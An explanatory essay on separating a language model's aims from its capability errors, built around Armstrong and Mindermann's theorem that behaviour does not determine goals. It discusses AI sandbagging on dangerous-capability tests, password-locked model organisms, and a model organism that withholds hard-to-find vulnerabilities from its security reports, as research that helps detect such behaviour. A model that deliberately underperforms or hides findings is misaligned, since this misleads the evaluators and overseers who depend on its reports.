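# Separating a language model's objective from its capability errors

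## Two readings of a wrong answer

A language model can give a poor answer for two reasons. It may have tried to give a good answer and failed, which is a capability error, or it may have aimed at something else. Here, "try" and "aim" describe what a model's outputs tend toward, and don't imply that the model wants anything.

The difference matters most when people test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons. Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a low score is reassuring only if the model could not do better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after reading that high scores would restrict their deployment.

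A model scores 40% on a hard science test. When a doctor has it summarise clinical trials, its summaries read well but leave out the main caveat, such as that a trial ran for only six months. Either the model aimed at a good answer and fell short, or it aimed at something else. In the first case, it may lack the chemistry and be unable to reliably pick out which qualification in a paper matters most. In the second, it may be aiming at text that pleases the reader in the summaries, and on the test at whatever a typical web page would say, including popular mistakes. It may also be able to do better but hold back because something in its input suggested that high scorers face restrictions. Holding back is a special case of aiming at something else because the low score is itself the target, whereas for the reader-pleasing model the missing caveat is only a by-product.

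Real models write such summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and checked whether their conclusions were broader than the originals'. For 100 medical articles that also had summaries by human experts, the odds of a broad, general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model called the drug effective and safe for that group without mentioning the doses or the 26 weeks.

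Peters and Chin-Yee offer two explanations, one involving lost capability and the other a wrong objective. Later training may have damaged a skill the model once had, or human raters may have preferred confident, widely applicable text during training, so that the model learned to produce it. They tested neither directly. Oddly, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, but this result fits either explanation. A model whose objective is accuracy should do better with the reminder, or at least no worse, so the result might be evidence of a wrong objective. But they suggest that the instruction may backfire as "don't think of a pink elephant" does in people, which would be a capability error. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models, though the ambiguity does.

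### From prompt to policy

The prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. The model receives it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7.

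The same model can therefore get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. For a given setting, the model's policy stays fixed, which is the full mapping from every possible prompt to the probabilities of the model's outputs. Nobody sees the whole policy, and a tester sees only several thousand outputs sampled from it, on prompts the tester happened to choose.

Training shapes the policy in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. In reinforcement learning, a human rater or an automatic checker scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics and science. This history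 can support either reading of a wrong answer. Pretraining leaves gaps in the model's knowledge, but it also favours likely text over true text. Similarly, raters reward good summaries but also some that only sound good.

### Four things called the objective

To state either reading precisely, we need a reward function, which represents what an agent is aiming for by giving each output in each situation a numerical score. Suppose one reward function scores summaries by how faithful they are and another by how much they please the reader. The summary without its caveat scores badly on the first and may score very well on the second.

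The word "objective" causes confusion because people use it for at least four things. Some mean the training loss, which is used to adjust the model during training but plays no part in producing outputs afterward. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the loss the base objective and argue that a model need not pursue it. They imagine a program that learns to reach the doors of mazes in which every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may steer expertly to the red objects instead.

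Others use "objective" to mean the goal stated in the prompt, such as "summarise this trial faithfully". The model may follow that instruction well, badly or not at all.

An observer can also attribute a reward function to the model based on its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective and define it as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is the family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, since anyone can write a function that fits its behaviour perfectly without explaining it, by assigning 1 to exactly what the bottle cap does and 0 to anything else.

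Finally, the network may contain a representation of a goal that steers its output. Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-objective for the criterion a network uses when it searches among options itself. Whether a system has one depends on how it works internally, and a bottle cap has none because it doesn't search. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goal representations in a coding model. They gave it lists of two to four small programming tasks and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose outputs encode the next task. They could read a description of the task from these heads three tokens before its code began, and another language model judged the description fitting in about nine cases out of ten. When they transplanted the signal into a program in a different programming language,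 the model usually carried out the same task there, in different code.

However, the prompt had spelled out each of those tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly retrieves its goal from the prompt rather than carrying it from token to token. Their experiment is good evidence that a network can encode a goal it was given, but much weaker evidence about unstated goals.

From here on, "objective" means the aim attributed to the model's outputs in a given account, written as a reward function. The training loss, the stated goal and the encoded goal keep their own names. A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's outputs and that the model does not disclose.

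This choice has a drawback, because observers have little to check their attributions against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose motives in most situations can reasonably be guessed to be feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. A no-free-lunch theorem shows formally that behaviour alone does not determine the goal behind it.

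### The "if" in "capable"

The word "capable" implies a condition. To say that a woman can swim is to say, roughly, that she would if she tried, which is true even while she is lying on the beach. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of ability. It has known difficulties as an account of people, but the idea carries over to models. A model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is directed at that task. A wrong answer then counts against the ability only if the model was aiming at a right one, so reading the 40% as a measure of ability assumes that the model was trying to answer correctly.

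Treating a right answer as evidence of ability also assumes that the model is trying to answer correctly. If a model has been told to reply "12" to everything, its answer to 5 + 7 is correct but isn't evidence that it can add. A tester can catch this by changing the numbers, which should change the answer if the model is adding, and by replacing the plus sign with the word "plus", which should not. This check works well against parroting but fails against a model that works out each sum and then deliberately adds one. Such a model responds to every change as a model that adds correctly would, and its outputs match those of a model with a real off-by-one fault, so the outputs alone cannot distinguish the two.

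Researchers define capability in several ways. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats it as a latent property, one that nobody observes directly and that explains success across tasks, and criticises evaluations that confuse it with propensity, a system's tendency to behave in one way or another. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses something easier to count. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ in a single attempt, the probability that it solves it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

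$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The average of $p$ over all questions is the model's accuracy, and the average of the formula is its capability at $k$ attempts. Two models with 40% accuracy can therefore differ in capability. A model with $p = 0.4$ on every question will find a correct answer within ten attempts more than 99% of the time, while one that always solves four questions in ten and never solves the rest will still have solved only 40% after ten attempts.

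The measure can overstate or understate a model's ability. Random guessing on a four-option test gives $p = 0.25$, and ten guesses include the right option 94% of the time, so a high figure may not reflect knowledge. A model that holds back can also keep $p$ close to zero on questions it could answer, and resampling would then wrongly indicate that it lacks the ability.

Testers respond with elicitation, which means using prompting or training to try to get the best performance a model is capable of. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps. Differences in elicitation changed the results on those tasks much more than differences between model versions did. If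 a better prompt raises the 40% to 70%, then 40% was not the model's limit. If no attempt raises it, either 40% was the limit or the attempts were too weak.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. The paper also separates underperformance that developers deliberately build in from underperformance that arises from what the model has learned. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is relative to the model's capability, which may be unknown. This is a problem for the tester, who is running the evaluation to measure that capability.

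Researchers avoid this circularity by using model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used password-locked models, which perform poorly unless the input contains a set string or format. Anyone with the password can measure the ability the model conceals. A model that came to sandbag without such training might behave differently, and Taylor, Black and colleagues describe their models as an imperfect proxy for it.

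### Tasks without an answer key

Unlike the science test, the summaries have no answer key. Many summaries of the same trial would be acceptable, and how much better one is than another depends on the judge. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries by their faithfulness to the original text, while granting that general statements can make science more accessible and that the evidence sometimes supports them. A judge who prized accessibility might well rank the summary without the caveat above the careful one. The judge's standard is therefore a third unknown, alongside the model's aim and its skill. A model that aims at a slightly different standard from the judge's can look just like one that shares the judge's standard but meets it imperfectly.

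Right-or-wrong tests also have known reference scores. A perfect score is 100%, and blind guessing among four options earns about 25%, so a score far below 25% would itself suggest that the model could tell which answers to avoid. An essay that a judge marks at six out of ten has no comparable chance score, and nobody knows what mark the model's best effort would have earned. Taylor and colleagues tested only tasks with clear correct answers, and they warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended ones.

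Some of the work where withholding effort would do the most harm is open-ended. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability from one that withholds effort on work that safety depends on, such as security review. The overseer, who may be a human or a weaker model, usually has to judge that work without a ground truth. The paper's test case is a model organism that scans code for vulnerabilities and leaves the hard-to-find ones out of its report, which still looks competent to a reviewer who would have missed them.

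## The theorem that behaviour does not fix goals

The proof that behaviour does not determine goals comes from research on people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether a machine could work out what a person wants by watching them.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person acts optimally, apart from random mistakes. But many human errors are systematic, because people forget things, hold false beliefs and plan only a few steps ahead. If someone makes the same mistake every day, an observer who assumes near-optimal behaviour will conclude that the person wants the result. To avoid this, the observer has to infer both what the person wants and how the person chooses actions based on those wants.

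### Planner, reward and policy

A commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. The environment has two states, dry and rain, and two actions, take and leave. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which here is one half whatever the commuter does. The starting state is dry, and there is no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an environment an MDP/R, a Markov decision process (the standard model of step-by-step decisions) without its reward function.

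Here the scores in a reward function $R$ run from −1 to 1. A policy $\pi$ assigns one action to each state, so the commuter has four possible policies. These policies are deterministic, unlike a language model's, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that the setting can also imitate random behaviour and that a state can include the whole history so far.

The planner $p$ takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A decomposition of the policy is a pair of planner and reward function that satisfies

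$$p(R)=\pi$$

Suppose the commuter never takes the umbrella. The natural explanation is that the commuter wants to stay dry but never checks the weather. To write this as a decomposition, let $R$ be 1 for leaving the umbrella on a dry day or taking it in the rain, 0 for taking it on a dry day, and −1 for leaving it in the rain. The planner finds the best action for a dry day and uses it every day. Given $R$, it returns "always leave", as observed. A commuter who likes getting wet and makes no mistakes would behave the same way.

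Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the policy perfectly, which is far more than anyone knows about a language model. Such an observer can already predict every action in every state, so more observation would not remove any remaining ambiguity.

### Theorem 1 and its one-line proof

Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for every policy $\pi$ and reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. Second, for every planner and every policy it can produce, there is a reward function from which the planner produces that policy.

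A planner that ignores its input and returns $\pi$ for every reward function proves the first part, because it returns $\pi$ for $R$ in particular. The second part is true by definition, since a planner can produce a policy only if it returns that policy for some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

The proof is short because it makes no assumptions about the person, the environment or the reward. It applies to every agent the framework can describe, so no experiment that only records behaviour can avoid this result. Observing the commuter doesn't rule out any reward function, even one that rewards having wet socks.

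Probabilities don't help by themselves. To judge how well a reward function explains the policy, the observer has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

This can't be calculated without $P(p)$, the probability of each planner before any observation. Suppose an observer considers ten reward functions for the commuter and treats all planners as equally likely. Each planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so a quarter of the planners assign "always leave" to any given reward function. "Always leave" is therefore equally probable under all ten, so observing it doesn't change the observer's beliefs about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's is-ought problem, the claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without an extra premise.

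### Three degenerate decompositions

A degenerate decomposition fits the policy perfectly but puts everything into the planner or everything into the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three, which look like this for the commuter:

| Decomposition | Dry, leave | Dry, take | Rain, leave | Rain, take | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Returns "always leave" for any reward function |
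| Greedy planner, reward for whatever was done | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner, negated reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

With the indifferent planner, the commuter wants nothing and leaves the umbrella behind purely from habit. With the greedy planner, the commuter's only aim is to leave the umbrella behind, which is the same trick as with the bottle cap. With the anti-greedy planner, the commuter dislikes leaving the umbrella behind but does it every time.

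These accounts also differ on which actions are mistakes. In the first two, the commuter makes none, because no other policy would have earned more reward. In the anti-greedy account, every action is a mistake that loses one unit of reward. None of the accounts fits the ordinary view that the commuter acts sensibly on dry days and forgets on wet ones.

### How much an observer can lose

A machine that doesn't know someone's reward function might still look for a cautious way to help. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, to show that caution has limits. The theorem concerns regret, which is the reward a policy fails to collect compared with the best policy for the same reward function. If $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward that $\pi$ can expect from state $s$, and $V_R^{*}(s)$ is the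 best achievable total, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)=V_R^{*}(s)-V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

If any reward function is possible, every policy $\pi$ that the machine could follow satisfies

$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s)$$

In the worst case, even the most careful policy has at least half the regret of the worst policy available to the machine.

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose a machine packs the commuter's bag for ten days. One reward function gives a point for each day the umbrella is in the bag, and its mirror image gives a point for each day it isn't. If the machine packs the umbrella on seven days, it misses three points under the first function and seven under the second. If it packs the umbrella on five days, it misses five points under either, half of the ten available.

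The same arithmetic applies in the general case. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the machine collect a total of $G$ over $t$ steps. If the most it could have collected is $M$ and the least is $m$, its regret is $M-G$. Under the mirror-image reward function, it collects $t-G$ and could have collected at most $t-m$, so its regret is $G-m$. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is at least $(M-m)/2$. Choosing the reward function with the largest gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the bound.

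*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem with an even smaller example. An agent moves between two states, and the true reward is for being in one of them, but the agent doesn't know which. The best it can do is alternate, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state is rewarded.

Everitt and colleagues were studying a different problem, in which a robot sees its reward through a faulty signal. One of their examples is a household robot whose signal is high when it stands in the shower. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a biased person's behaviour as a faulty signal of the ideal behaviour, and they credit Everitt and colleagues with the bound. One referee of an earlier draft saw little novelty in this part and thought the important result was the one about simplicity (NeurIPS, 2018). The bound holds only if every reward function's mirror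 image remains possible, so it is easy to avoid in principle. It no longer applies to an observer who knows that nobody wants the opposite of what the commuter wants.

### Older ambiguities with known remedies

Researchers already knew that the same behaviour can fit many reward functions. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two causes of this, assuming in both cases that the agent is optimal.

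One source of ambiguity is the choice of units. If four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an optimal agent behaves the same with either set in every environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial. They include the constant reward function in this category, because an agent that values everything equally might do anything, including what the observer saw. No number of experiments can rule it out, so they do not require a method to detect it.

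The other cause, experimental unidentifiability, arises when one environment doesn't reveal enough. A mouse that always turns left in a maze might want the cheese on the left or might be avoiding the light on the right. An experimenter can find out which by moving the cheese. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange the environment freely needs only a small number of experiments to learn everything about the reward that optimal behaviour can reveal.

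Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtain a similar result for an agent that favours better actions but sometimes picks each of the others, with a known amount of randomness. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined. A commuter of this kind would have four rewards and two observed probabilities, leaving two numbers undetermined. They also show that observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting future rewards, fixes the reward function up to a constant.

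All of these remedies assume that the observer knows the planner. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends them to several experts who share a reward function, but states that real people do not follow its idealised model.

When the planner is unknown, changing the environment does not determine the agent's goals. Suppose the commuter moves to a city where it rains every day and starts taking the umbrella. The move might have revealed a wish to stay dry or ended the habit of not checking the weather. An indifferent planner also fits the behaviour if it returns "leave" in the old city and "take" in the new one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat the ambiguity created by irrational agents as an additional, worse kind.

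### Why simplicity does not settle it

People usually get around no-free-lunch theorems by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Any number could come after 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people expect 10 because it follows a simple rule. An indifferent planner looks like the sort of contrived explanation that Occam's razor should rule out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A program of a few lines can print a million alternating zeros and ones, whereas almost certainly no program much shorter than a record of a million coin tosses can print that record. They write $K_L$ for the complexity in a programming language $L$. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs a higher probability, and in the standard version each extra bit of length halves that probability.

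Proposition 7 is that the three degenerate decompositions are among the simplest that fit the policy. To see why, start with the shortest program for any decomposition $(p,R)$ that fits, however sensible or strange. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the policy $\pi$. A few more lines turn $\pi$ into a planner that always returns it, and one more adds a reward of zero everywhere. The result is the indifferent decomposition, and its length exceeds the original program's by no more than the added lines. If $c$ is the most that such steps can add in the language, then

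$$K_L(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;\min_{(p,R):\,p(R)=\pi}K_L(p,R)+c$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner. The other two follow in the same way, because a program that runs the policy can easily check whether an action is the one the policy would choose, and score it accordingly.

The proposition shows only that the degenerate decompositions are within $c$ bits of the simplest one, not that they are the simplest. If $c$ were 100 bits, the standard prior could still favour the simplest by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Reviewing the draft, the NeurIPS referee who praised the simplicity result worried that if $c$ is large, a vast number of decompositions could be just as simple as the degenerate ones, and asked for an upper limit on $c$. The published version gives no figure and describes a reasonable language as one for which $c$ seems intuitively low enough.

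Proposition 8 concerns the opposite goal. Define $-p$ as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what $p$ would do. Given $-R$, it returns the same policy that $p$ returns given $R$. So if $(p,R)$ fits, $(-p,-R)$ fits too, and its program needs only two extra sign changes. Applying the same operation to $(-p,-R)$ gives back $(p,R)$, so the two pairs differ in complexity by at most $c$.

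For the commuter, the twin reverses which days count as mistakes. In the natural account, leaving the umbrella behind is right on dry days and wrong on rainy ones. With the signs reversed, the commuter wants to get wet, so leaving it behind is right in the rain and wrong on dry days. A machine designed to help would pack the umbrella on rainy days under the first account and remove it under the second. The twin's extra signs don't have to make it longer, because "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" take the same amount of code, and either sign of the reward function could be the one written down first.

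Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity, and sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't help. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. The other two can be made nearly as fast if planners can read the reward function's code; otherwise, the greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for every action it compares. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone fails because the greedy planner is tiny, and limiting the complexity of the reward function alone fails because a reward function that is always zero is as simple as possible.

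Another suggestion is to require that the planner and reward function be about equally complex, which would exclude all three. But someone could then use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others, adjusting the split until the complexities match. For example, the commuter might act out of habit when it rains and out of a love of leaving umbrellas behind when it's dry.

### The part that remains a conjecture

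The degenerate decompositions are simple, but Occam's razor misleads an observer only if the sensible one is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove that it is. They conjecture (Conjecture 9) that any reasonable decomposition of a human policy, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity. They admit that the support for this is mostly qualitative, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the original problem.

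They first argue that a reasonable decomposition contains a lot of detail. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full decomposition would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would need the same precision for every other bias in every situation.

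They add that much of this detail isn't in the policy. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A decomposition would therefore have to include judgements that depend on who makes them and when.

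Nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a long search. The economic theory of revealed preference comes closest, but it assumes that people choose rationally, so it counts every failure to reach an achievable goal as a sign that the person didn't want it.

These arguments make the conjecture plausible, but none of them measures complexity. The same NeurIPS referee at first called the corresponding assumption in the draft strong and unjustified, then accepted the authors' explanation and raised the score. Another referee complained that the paper made such strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment with humans.

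### Objections and replies

**The choice of language.** Complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct decomposition and every alternative takes millions of characters, and the razor would then pick the right answer. The complexities that two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claims to reasonable languages, those in which steps such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum are short. Defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem. Still, the designer of the special language would need to know the correct decomposition beforehand, and would therefore be building the missing assumption into the language.

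**The sensible decomposition might be the simplest.** A critic of the paper argued on an online forum that Occam's razor may be enough to pick out the sensible decomposition. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may work by way of their real goals and biases. If so, the shortest program for any degenerate decomposition would include those goals and biases too, because it contains the policy, and its few extra lines would make it more complex than the sensible one. This is consistent with Proposition 7. The critic added that the arguments for Conjecture 9 show that the sensible decomposition is complex, but supporting the conjecture requires showing that it's more complex than the shortest program for the policy.

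The critic also thought that the argument would prove too much, because it would apply to physics too. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, but one could instead propose a degenerate decomposition of the universe, with an empty beginning and a single law listing everything that ever happens. The critic asked why such decompositions should discredit the razor for preferences if they don't discredit it in physics.

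Armstrong replied that the sensible decomposition has to produce both the policy and the size of the person's error in each situation. Unless the errors can be calculated simply from the policy, a program that yields both must be longer. He thought the failure to find such a calculation was evidence that none exists. The critic answered that this assumes the point in dispute, since a program that already uses goals and biases to produce the policy would need almost no extra code to output the errors. Armstrong also rejected the comparison with physics. He said physicists mainly need to predict events, whereas an observer who knows the policy can already predict everything the person does and still has to separate goals from mistakes. The critic pointed out that physicists also ask what would have happened under different conditions, and for that they need the right division into laws and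 conditions.

The critic has the stronger logical argument, because Conjecture 9 is open and a very complex decomposition could still be the simplest available. But the objection doesn't show that the razor works. The critic suspected that it doesn't, partly because the simplest program for a human's behaviour may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. Someone would then have to decide which parts of the program to count as goals.

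A program contains more than its policy, because two programs can behave identically and still differ inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and she may want either to win his money or to charm him by letting him win. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below one half. Both call in this hand, but anyone reading the code would probably say that the first program's goal is to win money and the second's is to charm Bob.

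The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it does not rule out evidence from inside the agent. Using that evidence also requires an assumption, because someone reading the code has to trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it, and a brain has no labelled variables.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely infer one another's goals and that their judgements often match. Friends who see the commuter walk into a downpour without an umbrella will say that the commuter forgot it, and the commuter will probably agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The commuter's own explanation doesn't remove the need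 for them, because speaking is also behaviour, and the listener has to assume that the speaker is honest and understands their own motives.

A normative assumption can concern either half of the decomposition. If the friends assume that nobody likes being soaked, leaving the umbrella in the rain must be a mistake. If they instead assume that the commuter never makes mistakes, the same policy implies that the commuter prefers to leave it.

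It isn't clear how much one has to assume. A very weak assumption can exclude the three degenerate decompositions by name, but slightly altered versions of them would remain. Everitt and colleagues found that even fairly generous assumptions can be too weak in a related problem. They assumed that the reward signal was wrong in at most two states, and that the environment was easy to move around in and full of rewarding states. If there were ten states where the signal might be wrong, an agent that took all of this into account could still lose nine tenths of the best possible reward in the long run. Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful about people. They suggest that with a small set of assumptions about planners and rewards, enough data might settle the rest, but they do not say which assumptions.

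## The theorem applied to text generation

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about people, but their framework requires only states, actions and a rule for moving from one state to the next. Text generation has all of these, and researchers who train language models already describe it in these terms.

### States, actions and answers

In *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024), the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition function appends that token to the text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) also describes how the process ends. Each token scores zero until the model produces the one that marks the end of the answer. The completed answer then receives its score, and the process moves to a final state where no further score is possible.

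It is often easier to treat the whole answer as a single action. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer, the policy is $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of that answer to that prompt. The two descriptions agree, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A reward function $R(x,y)$ scores each answer to each prompt, and a planner turns $R$ into $\pi$. The prompt now plays the part of the dry or rainy morning, and the answer that of taking or leaving the umbrella.

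A chat model is in one respect easier to study than the commuter, since the observer knows the transition function exactly. This is no longer true when the model uses tools, because a web page or program then adds text that the model didn't write.

### Policies that sample

The theorem's policies are deterministic, but a language model samples its answers. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option chemistry question is B, and the model answers B with probability 0.2, C with 0.6, and A and D with 0.1 each.

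One remedy is to move the randomness into the state. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats sampling as a fixed function of the model's probabilities and a random number between 0 and 1. For the chemistry question, the function could return A for numbers below 0.1, B from 0.1 to 0.3, C from 0.3 to 0.9, and D above 0.9. Once the random number is part of the state, the model is deterministic, since a value of 0.5 always gives C. The theorem then applies without modification.

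Other researchers use a different kind of noise. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Sampling from those probabilities is equivalent to adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) use this equivalence to work out what a model would have written if something earlier had been different but the noise had been the same.

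The other remedy is to let planners return probabilities instead of single actions. The proof of the theorem's first part hardly changes, because a planner that ignores its input can return a set of probabilities as easily as an action. The greedy planner needs replacing, since it would answer C every time. A planner that picks each answer with probability proportional to $e^{R}$ reproduces $\pi$ when the reward function is $R=\log\pi$, because $e^{\log\pi}=\pi$. Using $e^{-R}$ and $R=-\log\pi$ instead also gives $\pi$, and this is the counterpart of the anti-greedy pair. This version for sampled answers goes slightly beyond what Armstrong and Mindermann prove, but uses the same ideas.

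### Four accounts of one answer

Each of these decompositions reproduces the model's probabilities on the chemistry question exactly:

| Account | Reward for A, B, C, D | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | Picks the best-rewarded option 60% of the time, but slips to B 20% of the time and to A and D 10% each |
| A wish for the truth, with a false belief | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Gives C a 60% chance of being right, B 20%, and A and D 10% each, and picks each option with that probability |
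| A wish to avoid the truth | 0, −1, 0, 0 | Recognises B and avoids it, but slips and picks it 20% of the time; otherwise picks C three times in four, and A and D one time in eight each |
| No aim | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Returns the same probabilities for any reward function |

The objective of avoiding the truth gives $0.8\times\tfrac{3}{4}=0.6$ for C and $0.8\times\tfrac{1}{8}=0.1$ for each of A and D. A sandbagging model might favour C because it is the most believable wrong answer.

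As with the commuter, reversing the reward function also reverses which choices are errors. Answering C is a capability error if the model's objective is to tell the truth, but a success if its objective is to avoid the truth, in which case the occasional B is the capability error.

In the account with the false belief, a model whose only objective was to be right, and which gave C a 60% chance, should answer C every time. Instead, the model picks each option with the probability it assigns to it, so by its own estimate it can expect to be right only 42% of the time ($0.6^2+0.2^2+0.1^2+0.1^2$). The planner therefore has to include the sampling step as well as the mistaken chemistry.

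Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but certainly not to assert it in half of its answers about it. If 60% of web pages on the chemistry question give C as the answer, a model whose objective is to produce typical text will answer C 60% of the time without making an error.

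A real multiple-choice answer can be just as ambiguous. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a test in which the user asks how someone probably modified a virus, says the right answer will help them build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter, then added a disclaimer that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. The paper favors the explanation that Gemma was torn between refusing and obeying the demand for a letter, since a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to announce it. But it allows that Gemma might have been trying to deceive and been unable to leave out the disclaimer, which would make the disclaimer a capability error.

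### What repeated sampling can change

It is tempting to think that enough answers would eventually settle the matter. Suppose a tester starts out 90% confident that the model can't do the chemistry and 10% confident that it is sandbagging. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing some answers:

$$\frac{P(\text{inability}\mid\text{answers})}{P(\text{sandbagging}\mid\text{answers})}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{inability})}{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{sandbagging})}$$

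Suppose the tester samples 100 answers and gets A ten times, B twenty times, C sixty times and D ten times. If both hypotheses predict the probabilities in the example, this sequence has a probability of $0.1^{10}\times0.2^{20}\times0.6^{60}\times0.1^{10}$ under each. The last fraction is therefore 1, and the odds stay at nine to one, as they would even after a million answers.

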